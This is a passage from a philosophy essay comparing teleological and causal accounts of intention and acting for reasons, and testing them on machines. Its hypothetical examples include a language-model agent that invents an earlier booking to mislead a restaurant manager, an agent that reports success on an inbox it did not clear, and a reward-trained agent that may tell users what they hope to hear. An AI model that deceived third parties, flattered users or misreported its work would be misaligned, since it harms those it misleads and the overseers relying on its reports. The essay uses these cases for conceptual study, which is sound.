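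Mistakes are a problem for this view. Suppose someone intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turning. She still intends to take the shortest route, but it is odd to say that she is on the way to doing so, since she no longer can. If we say she is, it is hard to explain what connects her steps to that route other than her intention to take it. The view also has trouble with intentions that involve no obvious activity, such as intending not to be hit by a car on the way home, or intending to have either wine or dessert but not both.

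*Disjunctivism about Intending* gives a better account of the wrong turning. It holds that someone acts with the intention of doing *A* if she is either doing *A* intentionally or performing a botched version of doing *A* intentionally. Successful and failed actions need not share a single mental state of intending. The walker's route is a botched case of walking home the shortest way, so we can describe her failure by comparison with success. This account keeps action basic, but it still has to explain what makes something a botched case of one action and not of another.

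### The tenant before Friday

The most serious difficulty for all these views is intentions that people have not yet acted on. If intending is directing effort at an end, it is not obvious what effort a tenant is making on Tuesday when she intends to write to her landlord on Friday.

Wilson responds that no such "pure" intending exists. He argues that when someone intends to do something later, she is already doing something now with that end, even if only keeping track of opportunities or biding her time. This is plausible for much of Tuesday. The tenant may turn down an invitation for Friday evening, or notice the landlord's address on an old bill and leave it on the table. It is less plausible at three in the morning, when she is asleep and still intends to write.

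Thompson's view handles sleep better, because someone can be writing a novel while she is asleep. But his view still requires some progress, however slight, and some intentions require no preparation. Someone might decide now to blink at three o'clock tomorrow. If deciding counts as the first step, then being under way amounts to little more than having decided, which a causalist would call a mental state.

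Perhaps the progress is in the person's thought. On one development of Thompson's view, someone who intends a future action grasps its structure of means and ends, so she at least knows ways she could do it. *Disjunctivism about Intending* gives the counterexample of an academic who intends to go abroad on sabbatical in three years. He has no idea what arrangements he will have to make, has put off finding out, and knows only that colleagues have managed it. His intention is little more than an entry in a mental diary, but it would be strange to deny that he has it.

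A teleologist could instead limit the account to what people are doing now. Michael Bratman gives a reason to do this, because he holds that "with the intention of" has two meanings. The phrase can state the aim of an action, as when the tenant types with the intention of finishing her letter. It can also state another part of the person's plan. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Veronica mops the kitchen with the intention of feeding her flamingo afterwards, but she is not mopping in order to feed it.

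Bratman also accepts that a creature with no plans could act intentionally on its desires. So directed effort might explain aims, while his planning account explains what the tenant has on Tuesday. This seems the most defensible position for a teleologist. But Wilson and Thompson both wanted a single explanation of intentional action, intention-with-which and prospective intention, and on this position directed effort does not explain the last of these.

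### Why intending brings desire and belief with it

Kieran Setiya raises a different problem. Suppose the tenant intends her typing to get the boiler repaired. It seems to follow that she in some sense wants the boiler repaired, and that she believes her typing is a means to that. This is easy to explain if an intention is a kind of desire that works together with beliefs about means. But if directing behaviour at an end is basic, and is not built out of desires and beliefs, the connection between her intention and these attitudes looks like a coincidence.

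Sehon can reply that we mention desires and beliefs to identify the goal. Metapsychology's review of his book, *Teleological Realism*, emphasises that Sehon takes these states to be real, but that their role in an explanation is to help us attribute goals. R1 already requires the tenant's action to be appropriate given what she believes, so we couldn't reasonably say that she is typing to get the repair if she believes that typing can't help.

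This explains why we should not attribute a goal without the matching belief, but not quite why a person cannot have the goal without the belief, which is what Setiya asks. If directing is a fact about the tenant that does not depend on how anyone interprets her, the best interpretation could sometimes be wrong. Sehon could reply that in such a case she would not count as directing her typing at the repair, but then his principles are part of what directing is, and directing is no longer entirely basic.

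Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, argues that the most basic explanation of an action cites reasons outside the agent, and that explaining it by her psychological states depends on being able to explain it this way. The broken boiler, for example, is a reason for the tenant to write, and we understand her belief about it partly through how her behaviour adapts to such reasons. Unlike Wilson and Sehon, Stout allows that a causal process produces this adaptation. If he is right, belief and desire accompany directed action because they consist partly in how action is directed.

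Huoranszki would question whether the connection always holds. If a bee acts intentionally without first representing what it wants, then directed behaviour can exist without the sort of desire and belief that a causalist has in mind. A teleologist still has to explain the human case, but the connection then looks more like a fact about creatures like us than part of the definition of intending.

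### Goals of value, and the four machines

A *thermostat*, which has a goal on the 1943 feedback definition, also does well on R1. If we attribute to it the goal of keeping its sensor at 20 degrees, nearly everything it does is appropriate to that goal. Sehon imagines a similar attempt to make a rock an agent by attributing to it a single desire, to follow the laws of physics. Everything the rock does is then appropriate to its goal, but it fails R2, because there is no reason why following the laws of physics would be of value to a rock. It also has too few goals, since Sehon thinks that an agent needs a complex set of them, which he calls "a life". The thermostat seems to fail for the same reasons, since a room at 20 degrees is of value to the people in it rather than to the thermostat, and the thermostat has no other goals.

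Sehon himself reaches a similar verdict on a machine. Stoutland reports that *Teleological Realism* denies agency to a heat-seeking missile, a plant turning towards the sun and a wasp, but accepts that a cat is an agent. The missile is the most relevant case here because it works much like the homing torpedo, which the feedback definition counts as purposeful. It also meets R1, since turning north is an appropriate way to hit an aircraft that has turned north. R2 excludes it because hitting the aircraft has no value for the missile.

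There is some reason to include value in an account of goal-directedness. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest, and appeals to value to explain the difference, since grubs are good for the woodpecker but coming to rest does not benefit the pendulum. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, makes value central to human action too, arguing that actions realise values. Sehon has a further reason to define goal-directed action strictly. In a later book, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation*, he equates goal-directed actions with intentional actions, free actions and actions for which we are responsible, so a definition that included the missile would also make it responsible for shooting down the aircraft.

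The wasp is a harder case for R2, because if grubs are good for a woodpecker, food is surely good for a wasp. Sehon thinks a wasp is very unlikely to have a system of values, and he thinks its evolutionary niche can explain its behaviour. He therefore requires a goal to have value from the thing's own perspective, as being fed or let outside does for a cat, and not merely to be good for it. Frankfurt's spider presumably fails this test too, although Frankfurt says it guides its legs and Huoranszki would say it acts intentionally. Teleologists therefore disagree about simple animals, and they will probably disagree about machines for the same reason.

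A *chess program* does better on R1 than the thermostat, since it finds appropriate moves in positions nobody has seen before. It also scores some positions as better than others. This lone score gives us little reason to say that winning is of value to the program, though it may look like having values. If a programmer reversed the scores, the program would play to get checkmated as skillfully as it used to play to win, and nothing else in it would conflict with the change. If someone reversed a chess player's desire to win, the change would clash with her pride, her friendships at the club and her hopes for the next tournament. That may be why Sehon asks for a complex set of goals.

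Sehon's method cannot easily identify the goal behind the *chat model*'s answer of "1932" to the question about the bridge, because several goals would make that answer appropriate. Following Sehon's treatment of blushing, we could change the circumstances so that the true date is no longer useful. For example, the user might say that she is writing a quiz and needs a believable wrong answer. If the model still replies "1932", it is producing the date the way Sehon blushes. A reply of "1934" would show the model adapting its answer to what she needs, which is some evidence of a goal, although it leaves open whether helping her has any value for the model.

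The language-model agent that invented an earlier booking to get a restaurant table resembles the woman who goes in for her glasses, because one act has two expected results, getting a table and giving the manager a false belief. But she could get her glasses without waking her friend, whereas the agent's invented booking gets a table only if the manager believes it. So if the agent directs its message at getting the table, and does so because it has worked out what the manager will believe, then on Wilson's account it also directs the message at misleading him. Frankfurt's idea of guidance also seems to apply, since the agent reads each reply and can change course. It is debatable, though, whether the language model does the guiding or the whole system does, including the program that runs the model.

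R2 is harder to satisfy. The table is of value to the user, but that alone doesn't exclude the agent, because people often pursue goals that someone else has set. In one of Sehon's examples, a boy called Hayden shucks corn because his father told him to. It is easy to see why obeying would matter to Hayden, who may want to please his father, avoid an argument, or get the job done and go out. We can say that the agent booked the table because the user told it to, but it is unclear what would make obeying the user matter to the agent. If nothing does, then by Sehon's standard the agent did not intend to mislead the manager, or even to get the table.

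If we treat such a system as an agent, Sehon's method can make it seem more devious than it is, because the method looks for the most rational interpretation. When the agent reported success without clearing the inbox, it may have tried to clear the inbox and failed, or it may have aimed to look as though it had finished. Sehon's principles favour the second interpretation, because it makes the agent competent, though deceptive. This preference is usually reasonable with people, because we already know that they have goals and mostly pursue them sensibly. Applying it to a language model assumes much of what we are trying to find out.

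## Whether acting for an end requires an inner cause

Sehon identifies a person's goal as the one that makes their behaviour most rational, but two goals may make it equally rational. In an example from Alfred Mele, which Löhrer quotes, Al has two reasons to mow his lawn this morning: it suits his schedule, and it would let him get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by mowing at dawn. Al mows for only one of these reasons. Causalists think that which one it is must depend on what caused him to mow.

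### Davidson's challenge

Neither side needs to deny that Al's movements have causes. Schueler, in *Interpretative Explanations*, notes that everyday explanations of action often state a purpose, although the events that make up an action are open to causal explanation. The dispute is over whether Al's reason has to be one of the causes. Davidson argued in 1963 that it does. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, sets out his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

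1. A person may have a reason that would justify her action and yet not act for that reason.
2. So explaining her action takes more than finding a reason that would justify it. Something must connect the reason with what she did.
3. Causation is the best candidate for that connection.
4. So we should take the reasons for which people act to be causes of their actions.

If Al's wish to keep to his schedule made him start the mower, then he mowed for convenience, and his grudge had no effect. The argument claims only that causation is the best candidate, so a good enough rival account would defeat it. Queloz (2018) points out in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism* that such an account must explain both how we can tell which reason Al acted on and what makes it true that he acted on that one.

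Causalism does little to help us find out why Al mowed. As Löhrer observes, a causalist cannot watch the causal chain from Al's brain to the mower, so she has to study what Al says and does, just as a teleologist would. When asked what makes the explanation true, a teleologist can answer that Al directed his mowing at saving time. Löhrer, drawing on *The Davidsonian Challenge to the Non-Causalist* (2016), which he wrote with Sehon, calls this a stalemate, because each side names a fact that would settle the matter and neither has independent evidence for it. This seems a little generous to the teleologist. We understand causation from many other cases, whereas "Al directed his mowing at saving time" comes close to repeating that he mowed in order to save time.

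### What Al would have done otherwise

Sehon has more to offer than that. He argues that explanations by purpose support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, sets out two kinds. If someone did *B* in order to achieve *G*, then, other things being equal,

- if achieving *G* had required *C* instead, she would have done *C*;
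- if she had not had the goal *G*, she would not have done *B*.

If Al mowed for convenience, he would have waited until evening had that suited him better, and he would have mowed even if his neighbour had been away. If he mowed for revenge, he would have chosen whatever hour annoyed her most.

Reserve reasons complicate the test. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* describes a shopper who goes to the supermarket because it discounts avocados every Thursday. She is also running out of yogurt, but she never thinks of it. If the shop had cancelled the discount, she would have looked at her checklist, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. So it is false that she would not have gone without the discount, even though she went only for the avocados. But if the greengrocer had offered the discount instead, she would have gone there. A teleologist can therefore still identify her reason, but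 has to vary the means to each goal as well as remove the goals.

Barry gives a harder case. Robyn is so afraid of her cat that there is less than a 5% chance she will bring herself to wave it off her keyboard. She decides to do it and, to her surprise, manages. She would have done nothing in most situations like this one, yet she plainly acts intentionally. Whether she does so seems to depend on what happened this time.

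Sehon can accept this if the counterfactuals are only evidence of a goal. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that facts about what people direct their behaviour at make the counterfactuals true, not the other way round. But then the counterfactuals help us tell which reason Al acted on without explaining what it is for him to act on it.

Other non-causal answers appeal to the agent's own understanding. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, finds in Anscombe the idea that Al's reason is the one he knows to be his without observing himself. Since Al might deceive himself, Kietzmann adds a condition from Georg Henrik von Wright, that the reason should also fit Al's character and biography. This fairly describes how we settle such questions about people, but it is less useful for a machine, because we would first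 need grounds for thinking the machine knows its own reasons.

Capraru accepts that teleologists have met Davidson's challenge, but raises another. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons. If reasons do not cause actions, this looks like an enormous coincidence. Wilson treats it as a fundamental fact about agency that people with no objective in view don't even try to act. Capraru replies that people's rationality varies with ordinary causes. Someone short of sleep may eat a whole pie she meant to share with her guests, and behave sensibly again after a good night's rest.

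This is a strong reason to think that whatever gives people their reasons also affects what they do, but it does not quite show that acting for a reason *consists* in that effect. Capraru argues that acting for a reason probably does consist in it, since otherwise we would have to explain why an action directed at an end always has the right cause. A teleologist such as Stout can explain this, because he thinks a causal process adapts behaviour to reasons.

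### Norm and the Martians

Mele's main counterexample concerns a man called Norm, who is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his intention, paralyse him, and use electrical jolts to move his muscles as he planned. They will release him if he shows any sign of changing his mind. His movements fit his goals, so Sehon's account seems to count them as actions. Mele thinks that Norm is not acting, because the Martians are moving him. If so, behaviour can fit a person's goals without being his action, and action presumably also requires the right causal link between his own states and his movements.

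Sehon replies that Norm does act, because we would hold him fully responsible if he had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that we would hold Norm responsible only if we already believed that squeezing the trigger was his action. Sehon's other argument is better. In it, doctors fit a device in Jane's paralysed finger and another in her brain, which detects when she is about to move the finger. A computer then moves it just as she planned. Sehon thinks we would treat these movements like anything else she does. The reviewer imagines a woman whose whole body works this way and argues that the computer raises her hand, so she doesn't. By that reasoning, nobody could pick up a cup with a brain-controlled artificial arm. Nor could a language model send an email, because it only produces the request that the surrounding program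 carries out.

The example also does not remove the inner cause. The Martians move Norm up the ladder because they have read his intention, so his intention is one of the causes of his climbing. A causalist who denies that Norm acts must say that his intention causes the climbing in the wrong way.

In a second version, the Martians move Norm before he has thought of the ladder. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting, because he would be amazed to find himself climbing, and his amazement would make no sense if climbing were his goal. The reviewer answers that people's own behaviour often surprises them. He gives the example of being deep in thought and finding himself beside the stove, drawn there by the smell of fresh cookies.

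A third version causes Sehon more trouble. Norm wants both to climb the ladder and to clean the garage, and he hasn't decided between them when the Martians send him up the ladder. The climb fits one of his goals. Sehon could say that Norm wants to climb but has not directed anything at climbing. That seems correct, but the obvious explanation is that Norm has not formed an intention, which is the kind of inner state that causalists think an action needs.

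### The climber who lets go

Causalists have a problem of their own, which Davidson himself noticed. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Such cases, known as *deviant causal chains*, show that a reason can cause the behaviour it favours without the person acting for that reason.

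Davidson required the reason to cause the action "in the right way", but doubted that anyone could specify that way. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, asks whether Davidson's "because" is as unexplained as his opponents' if we leave the details to science.

Some deviant chains go wrong only after the person has acted. In another of Davidson's examples, a gunman's shot misses his victim but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman fires intentionally but does not kill intentionally. A causalist can handle this case fairly well by requiring events to follow the gunman's plan, which did not include the pigs. The climber's case is harder because the chain goes wrong between his thought and the movement of his hands.

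In one proposal, Mele requires an intention to cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. He imagines agents whose brains block any signal to the muscles that comes from nervousness. Löhrer objects that this requirement excludes too much, since an athlete may perform at her best only because her intention to do so makes her nervous, and still act intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different solution, which requires the movement to be sensitive to what needs doing. The climber's hands would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch held the rope to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would have adjusted. This requirement also gives the right answer about the athlete, because her nerves may speed her up but do not stop her adjusting her stride.

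The repair works because it requires the movement to adapt to what would achieve the end, and a teleologist will say that this concedes the point. Huoranszki argues that nobody can explain what makes a causal chain non-deviant without mentioning what the behaviour is for. A causalist can reply that adapting is a causal process, as in a homing torpedo. That is true, but a causal theory with this requirement is fairly close to Stout's teleological one.

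Barry argues that teleologists have to deal with deviance too. Andy, who is terrible at basketball, throws the ball wildly, intending that very throw to score. It veers off, but an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, starting a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. The throw scores, as Andy intended, but he does not score intentionally. So Wilson and Ginet also need a clause about how the result comes about.

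Another of Barry's cases is less convincing. A hypnotist makes a woman want to impress him, and she buys hockey tickets to do it. Barry denies that she buys them intentionally, but it seems more natural to say that she buys them intentionally but not freely. If a goal installed by someone else could never give rise to an intention, training could never produce a machine that intends anything, whatever happened inside it.

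### An answer that earns two rewards

In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, Löhrer (2006) finds an unsolved problem on each side of the debate about human action. Causalists have no causal account of deviant causal chains, and teleologists have trouble assessing counterfactual situations. Both problems are easier to study in a machine, because an experimenter can rerun it in changed circumstances and change its internal states.

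Suppose developers have trained an agent with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for the user's approval. A user asks it to check the total of her budget and says she hopes it is right. The agent replies, correctly, that it is, and she is delighted. The reply earns both rewards whether the agent was reporting the sum or telling her what she hoped to hear, so the rewards for this reply cannot show which end it served.

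A causalist would look inside the agent. Suppose she finds that it gives each possible reply two scores, one for accuracy and one for expected approval. Finding both scores is not enough, just as it is not enough to find both of Al's reasons. She has to change one score while holding the other fixed. If the reply changes when she lowers the accuracy score but not when she lowers the approval score, the agent answered as it did for the sake of accuracy.

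A teleologist would change the situation rather than the scores. He might put a mistake in the budget and keep the hopeful message. He might also keep the correct total and have the user say she hopes there is a mistake, because otherwise she has overspent. If the agent gives the true result in both cases, accuracy is the better interpretation of its goal. Sehon would call the reply an action only if accuracy were also of value to the agent.

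These methods will usually agree if both investigators are careful. A careless teleologist might delete only the remark about what the user hopes. An agent that had been trying to please the user might then aim for accuracy instead and give the same reply, much as the shopper would have chosen yogurt. Testing the agent on the budget with a mistake in it would reveal that it had been trying to please.

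A careless causalist can also go wrong, by assuming that whatever the agent's pursuit of an end causes is done for that end. The agent might spend so many steps composing a message to please the user that it reaches its step limit, and the surrounding program then sends a standard notice that reads "No errors found". As in the climber's case, the agent's pursuit of approval has caused a result that fits its end, a message that pleases her, but the agent did not send that message in order to please her. If the standard notice had read "Check incomplete", the same process would have sent that instead.

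The teleologist and the causalist disagree more seriously if the agent has learned that users approve of correct answers, whatever they say they hope for. The true reply then always gets the highest approval score, and the agent tells the truth in every test. The teleologist concludes that it aims at accuracy. The causalist finds that lowering the approval score changes the reply and lowering the accuracy score does not, so she concludes that it aims to please. She seems to have the better case, because if later training taught the agent that some users prefer a comforting falsehood, it would presumably start telling them one. The teleologist could add this to his counterfactuals, but he would then be considering what a changed agent would do rather than what this agent would do in changed circumstances.

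The opposite case favours the teleologist. An agent might give accurate replies in every test without having an accuracy score. It could add up short budgets itself, send long ones to a spreadsheet, and recall some common sums from training. Sehon expects something similar in people. In a passage quoted by Capraru, he says that each goal-directed action has its own causal story, but that these stories need not have anything in common in the terms of physical science. Capraru replies that cognitive scientists might still find a common pattern, as biologists did with natural selection, which works through very different physical processes. A causalist who accepts that reply can say that this agent aims at accuracy, but she can no longer expect to find the aim in a single inner state.

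## Trying to achieve something and intending it

If intending an end is directing effort at it, then everyone who tries to achieve something intends to achieve it. The tenant who has yet to start her letter is a problem for this account because she seems to intend something without trying to do it. Michael Bratman argues that people can also try to do things without intending to do them.

### Two targets and one prize

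Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, builds his argument on a series of video games. In the simplest, a player steers a missile towards a target. She is good at such games, but this one is hard and she doubts that she will succeed. She hits the target through skill, and so hits it intentionally. Next she plays two of these games at once, one with each hand, and hits target 1 but misses target 2. She still hits target 1 intentionally.

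In the last version, the machines are linked so that she cannot hit both targets. If she is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. She wins a prize for hitting either one. She knows all this and still plays both games.

Suppose she has a 20% chance of hitting each target, the two attempts are independent, and any two hits would come at the same moment. Playing one game gives her a 20% chance of the prize. Playing both gives her a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of hitting exactly one target and winning the prize, and only a 4% chance of hitting both and shutting down the machines. If her chance at each target is *p*, playing both is better whenever *p* is below one half, because then 2*p*(1 − *p*) > *p*.

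The argument then goes as follows:

1. If someone is rational, it must be possible, given what she believes, for her to carry out all her intentions together.
2. The player knows that she cannot hit both targets, so if she intended to hit target 1 and also intended to hit target 2, she would be irrational.
3. She is not irrational, since playing both games is a sensible way to go after the prize.
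4. She treats the two games alike, so if she intends to hit one target, she also intends to hit the other.
5. So she doesn't intend to hit target 1 and doesn't intend to hit target 2, although she is trying to hit each of them.

The first premise rests on the role of intentions in coordinating what people do. Bratman can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing he has time for only one. But if he *intends* to do both, he cannot make a workable plan for the day, and neither can anyone relying on him.

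The player is trying to hit each target, not just one or the other, because she is making a separate attempt with each hand, and each hand follows the movements of its own target. Someone who fires a single gun at two targets standing close together is only trying to hit one or the other. Bratman suggests that the player intends to *try* to hit each target, or perhaps to hit target 1 if she can and target 2 if she can.

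Bratman used the argument against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must intend to do it. To argue against that view, he also needed the claim that if the player hits target 1, she hits it intentionally. The argument against equating trying with intending is harder to reject because it does not need this claim.

### McCann's reply

Hugh McCann (1991) defends the link between trying and intending. The player works out how target 1 is moving, corrects her aim, and stops when she sees that she has hit it, just as people do when they intend to hit something. Bratman later said that she merely "endeavours" to hit each target, guided by a desire. McCann objects that this adds another state very like intention, and that it means she can move the joystick "with the intention of" hitting target 1 without intending to hit it. If people intended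 only to try, those who tried and failed would still have acted as they intended, which McCann doubts.

If trying does involve intending, the player intends to hit each target, and we should give up the premise that rational intentions must always be compatible. They usually should be, but sometimes there is a good reason to make an exception. Bratman answers that the player has no such reason, because she can pursue the prize just as well by trying to hit each target without intending to. But this answer assumes that trying and intending are different, which McCann denies.

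Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, proposes a weaker rule that McCann's side could accept. Under this rule, intending two incompatible ends is irrational only if one believes that *intending* one of them would prevent the other. The player doesn't believe this, because she will probably miss target 2 however firmly she intends to hit it. If she were sure to hit target 2 whenever she intended to, intending to hit it would prevent her from hitting target 1, and the rule would forbid intending both.

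The probabilities give some support to McCann's side. With an 80% chance at each target, playing both games would be foolish, because it would cut her chance of the prize from 80% to 32%. Yet the two ends are just as incompatible as before, and only the effect of pursuing both on her chance of winning has changed. So it is not obvious that incompatibility alone makes a pair of intentions irrational.

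Still, Bratman has identified a real difference between trying to achieve something and intending it. Suppose a woman applies for jobs in Leeds and Bristol, and the employers have agreed that an offer from one cancels her application to the other. She prepares equally hard for both interviews but makes no plans that depend on living in either city. McCann could attribute this to her doubts about getting the jobs, but doubt alone does not explain it. Bratman describes intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he may well forget. He doesn't believe he will stop, but as long as he intends to, he has reason not to agree to be somewhere else at that time. If the applicant intended to move to Leeds, she would have ruled out Bristol, but she is keeping both options open.

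The difference between trying to achieve something and intending it may matter less for questions of blame. A man might poison the wine of two rivals, knowing that as soon as one collapses the other will put down his glass. He tries to kill each of them and knows that he cannot kill both. If one dies, few people would accept the defence that he never intended to kill that one. Bratman can at least agree that the man killed his rival intentionally, because on Bratman's view people can do intentionally what they did not, strictly speaking, intend. So for someone to have misled another person intentionally, it may be enough that she was trying to, whether or not she had a settled plan.

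### Moving one's tongue

Brian O'Shaughnessy describes a more ordinary kind of trying without intention. A man absorbed in a book moves his tongue around his mouth without noticing. Unlike his heartbeat, this movement is something he does. In *The Will*, O'Shaughnessy holds that all bodily action involves striving, and he calls acts like this one *sub-intentional* because the man does not do them intentionally under any description. A woman who crosses her arms for no particular reason knows that she is crossing them, but the man, if asked why he is moving his tongue, will say that he didn't know he was.

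The example doesn't seriously threaten a teleological account, because the movement doesn't seem to be for anything. It shows that there can be effort without intention, but the account concerns effort directed at an end. Suppose instead that the man has a crumb stuck behind a tooth. Without his noticing, his tongue pushes at it from one side and then the other, and stops when the crumb comes loose. This does seem to be effort directed at an end, without anything we would ordinarily call an intention.

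A teleologist could say that the man intends to remove the crumb without being aware of it. Huoranszki, who thinks that bees act intentionally, might well agree. The teleologist could instead say that the man isn't guiding his tongue, and that it adjusts itself much as his pupils do. That seems less plausible, since he can stop as soon as he notices. It may be better to accept that some actions are purposive but not intentional. John Hyman's theory of human action, which Bianchi discusses in *On Action and Integration*, leaves room for this. Hyman holds that a human action is one that results from a person's cognitive and motor systems working together, and he does not mention intention.

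There may be many such actions. Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that philosophers overlook habitual, skilled and very fast actions, as well as those that emotion causes directly. People take many of these actions, even their own, to be intentional because they find it easy to explain them by beliefs and desires. If a friend points out what his tongue is doing, the man may reply that he was getting rid of a crumb and sincerely believe that he had meant to.

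### Effects that someone foresees

People also do things knowingly without aiming at them. In Bratman's example, a man runs a marathon in shoes that are a family heirloom and notices that he is wearing them down. Bratman thinks the man wears them down intentionally but does not intend to. The evidence is that he doesn't look for ways to do it, and wouldn't start dragging his feet if the shoes were holding up. But he does intend to reach the track by nine, though only as a means to running, and he will look for a taxi if his bus doesn't come.

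In an example from Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house discovers that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping because he wants his pay. It seems right to say that he poisons the people inside intentionally, although he is not trying to harm them.

A teleological account of intention handles these cases well, since neither man directs his effort at the effect he foresees. But the cases make it risky to infer "she was aiming at it" from "she did it intentionally".

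In the restaurant case, if the agent gets the table, another party may go without one. The agent may foresee this, but it doesn't need it to happen. If the manager found a spare table, the agent would have no reason to make anyone else miss dinner. But it does need the manager to believe its story. If he starts to doubt it, an agent that is trying to mislead him will probably support the story, perhaps by inventing the name of the person who took the call.

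### What a plan adds

Bratman begins with intentions for the future, which effort does least to explain. When the tenant decides on Monday to write on Friday, she stops weighing up whether to write, though she will reconsider if she hears that the landlord is already sending a plumber. She turns down a trip that would take up all of Friday, and she starts to think about means, such as finding the landlord's address.

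Making some decisions beforehand has practical benefits, because people have little time to think and often have to act when they cannot think clearly. It also lets others rely on them. But a practice that is useful in general may not be useful on a particular occasion, and McCann was among the first to raise this sort of doubt about Bratman's rules. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) therefore adds another reason to follow them, that keeping one's plans consistent and stable is connected with governing one's own life.

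None of these four features obviously requires consciousness. A machine could have them if an internal state, or a record it uses, played the same role in its later actions.

### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe instead required that someone who acts intentionally know what she is doing without having to watch herself. For example, a woman who signs her name with her eyes shut knows that she is signing it, but she would have to look to see whether the pen has run out of ink.

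Anscombe illustrated what is special about this knowledge with a story retold in Tolvanen's *Intentions in tension* (2019). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list includes butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. Tolvanen uses the contrast to explain how desires and intentions differ from beliefs. For Anscombe, it also shows that someone who knows what she is doing has more than an accurate record of her own behaviour.

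Donald Davidson doubted that people always have this knowledge. His example is a man who presses hard as he writes, trying to make ten carbon copies, without knowing whether the marks are going through. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally but doesn't know it. One reply is that he does know he is engaged in making ten copies, even if he may have to go over some again. A more cautious view is that he must at least know what he is trying to do. This requirement is still substantial, since the man with the crumb does not meet it.

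In ordinary usage, acting intentionally seems to require being aware of doing so. Bridewell, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, describes experiments in which Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that people expect this awareness. In Bridewell's illustration, a woman means to give away her old coat but cannot find it. She takes a box of other things to a donation centre, not knowing that her mother has put the coat in it. She intended to donate the coat and did, but she didn't donate it intentionally, because she was unaware of doing so.

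To answer Anscombe's question "Why are you doing that?", a person must also give their reason. If Carruthers is right, though, people can answer fluently even when they had no reason, so an answer does not prove that the action was intentional.

### Software with intentions on a list

In the 1980s Bratman worked with artificial intelligence researchers who wanted programs to spend less time deliberating. Their work drew on his theory and led to the *belief-desire-intention* approach to software. A program built this way stores beliefs about its surroundings, desires it might satisfy, and intentions, which are the plans it has adopted. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, discards options that conflict with its intentions, and carries out the next step of a plan. It typically keeps an intention until it has achieved it or finds that it cannot.

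A delivery robot might adopt a plan to take a parcel to room 4 by noon. If it were then asked to collect something from another building at 11:55, its program would reject the request because it conflicts with the plan, without comparing the merits of the two errands. If the lift were out of order, the robot would look for another way up.

This is close to Bratman's description, but Bridewell warns that words like "intention" mean much less here than they do in everyday talk. If we know that a friend intends to catch a ferry, we can predict that she will notice a traffic report on the radio. A program may have an item on its intention list without attending to anything differently. Still, the list determines what the robot will do and rules out conflicting errands, so on the planning account the robot has a better claim to intend something than many cleverer machines.

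### The four test cases again

In a very undemanding sense of "trying", a thermostat tries to keep its sensor at 20 degrees. But it never settles on a course of action, and if the boiler fails it can't look for another source of heat. It also doesn't rule out conflicting plans. If someone also connects it to an air conditioner set to 18 degrees, the heating and the cooling will work against each other. And it has nothing resembling knowledge of what it is doing.

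A classical chess program reasons about means far more than a person could, but it usually lacks commitment. After each reply it searches again, and it will abandon a promising attack for a line that scores slightly better. A human player sticks with her attack partly because she has no time to reconsider everything, whereas a program that can search millions of positions gains less from sticking to a plan. Bridewell says that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat Lee Sedol, has nothing in its structure that corresponds to an intention, although people naturally describe it as wanting to win. A chess program can print the line of play it expects, which is a little like answering "Why that move?", although the program does not register that anyone has asked for a reason. In one respect the printed line is better than the explanations that Carruthers distrusts, because it comes from the same search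 that selected the move.

The chat model that answers "1932" has hardly anything to plan. If the user asks why it gave that date, it can reply with an explanation, but another model could read the same conversation and write an equally convincing one. The explanation is therefore weak evidence that the first model knew what it was doing when it answered. Better evidence would have to connect the explanation with whatever produced the date.

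The *language-model agent* might have all four of the features that Bratman describes. Many such agents write themselves a list of steps and reread it, although it takes experiments to find out whether a model also has unwritten plans. The written list may work like the shopper's list or like the detective's record. An experimenter could test this by changing "Friday" to "Saturday" on the list before the agent contacts the restaurant. If the agent then asks for a table on Saturday, the list is guiding its actions. If it asks for Friday and later corrects the list to match, the list is more like a record.

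An agent could intend to get a table in this sense without having any settled intention to mislead the manager. The best evidence of whether it has one is in the messages that follow its false story about an earlier booking. An agent that has settled on making the manager believe the story should avoid any answer that undermines it, and should have a phone number or a date ready if he asks for one. Suppose he asks whether the user has eaten there before, and the agent replies that the user has only just heard of the restaurant. That agent has no such plan, or carries it out very badly, though it may still have been trying to mislead him when it wrote the story.

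## Purposes from design, training and use

A language-model agent may follow a plan for getting a restaurant table, but the user is the one who wants to eat there. So even when a machine's behaviour clearly serves a purpose, that purpose may be derived from people, as a thermostat's is. The main alternative is that a machine can get a purpose from its own past, much as a heart does.

### What a thing is for

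The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, explains functions by history. Roughly, an item has the *proper function* F if it meets one of two conditions:

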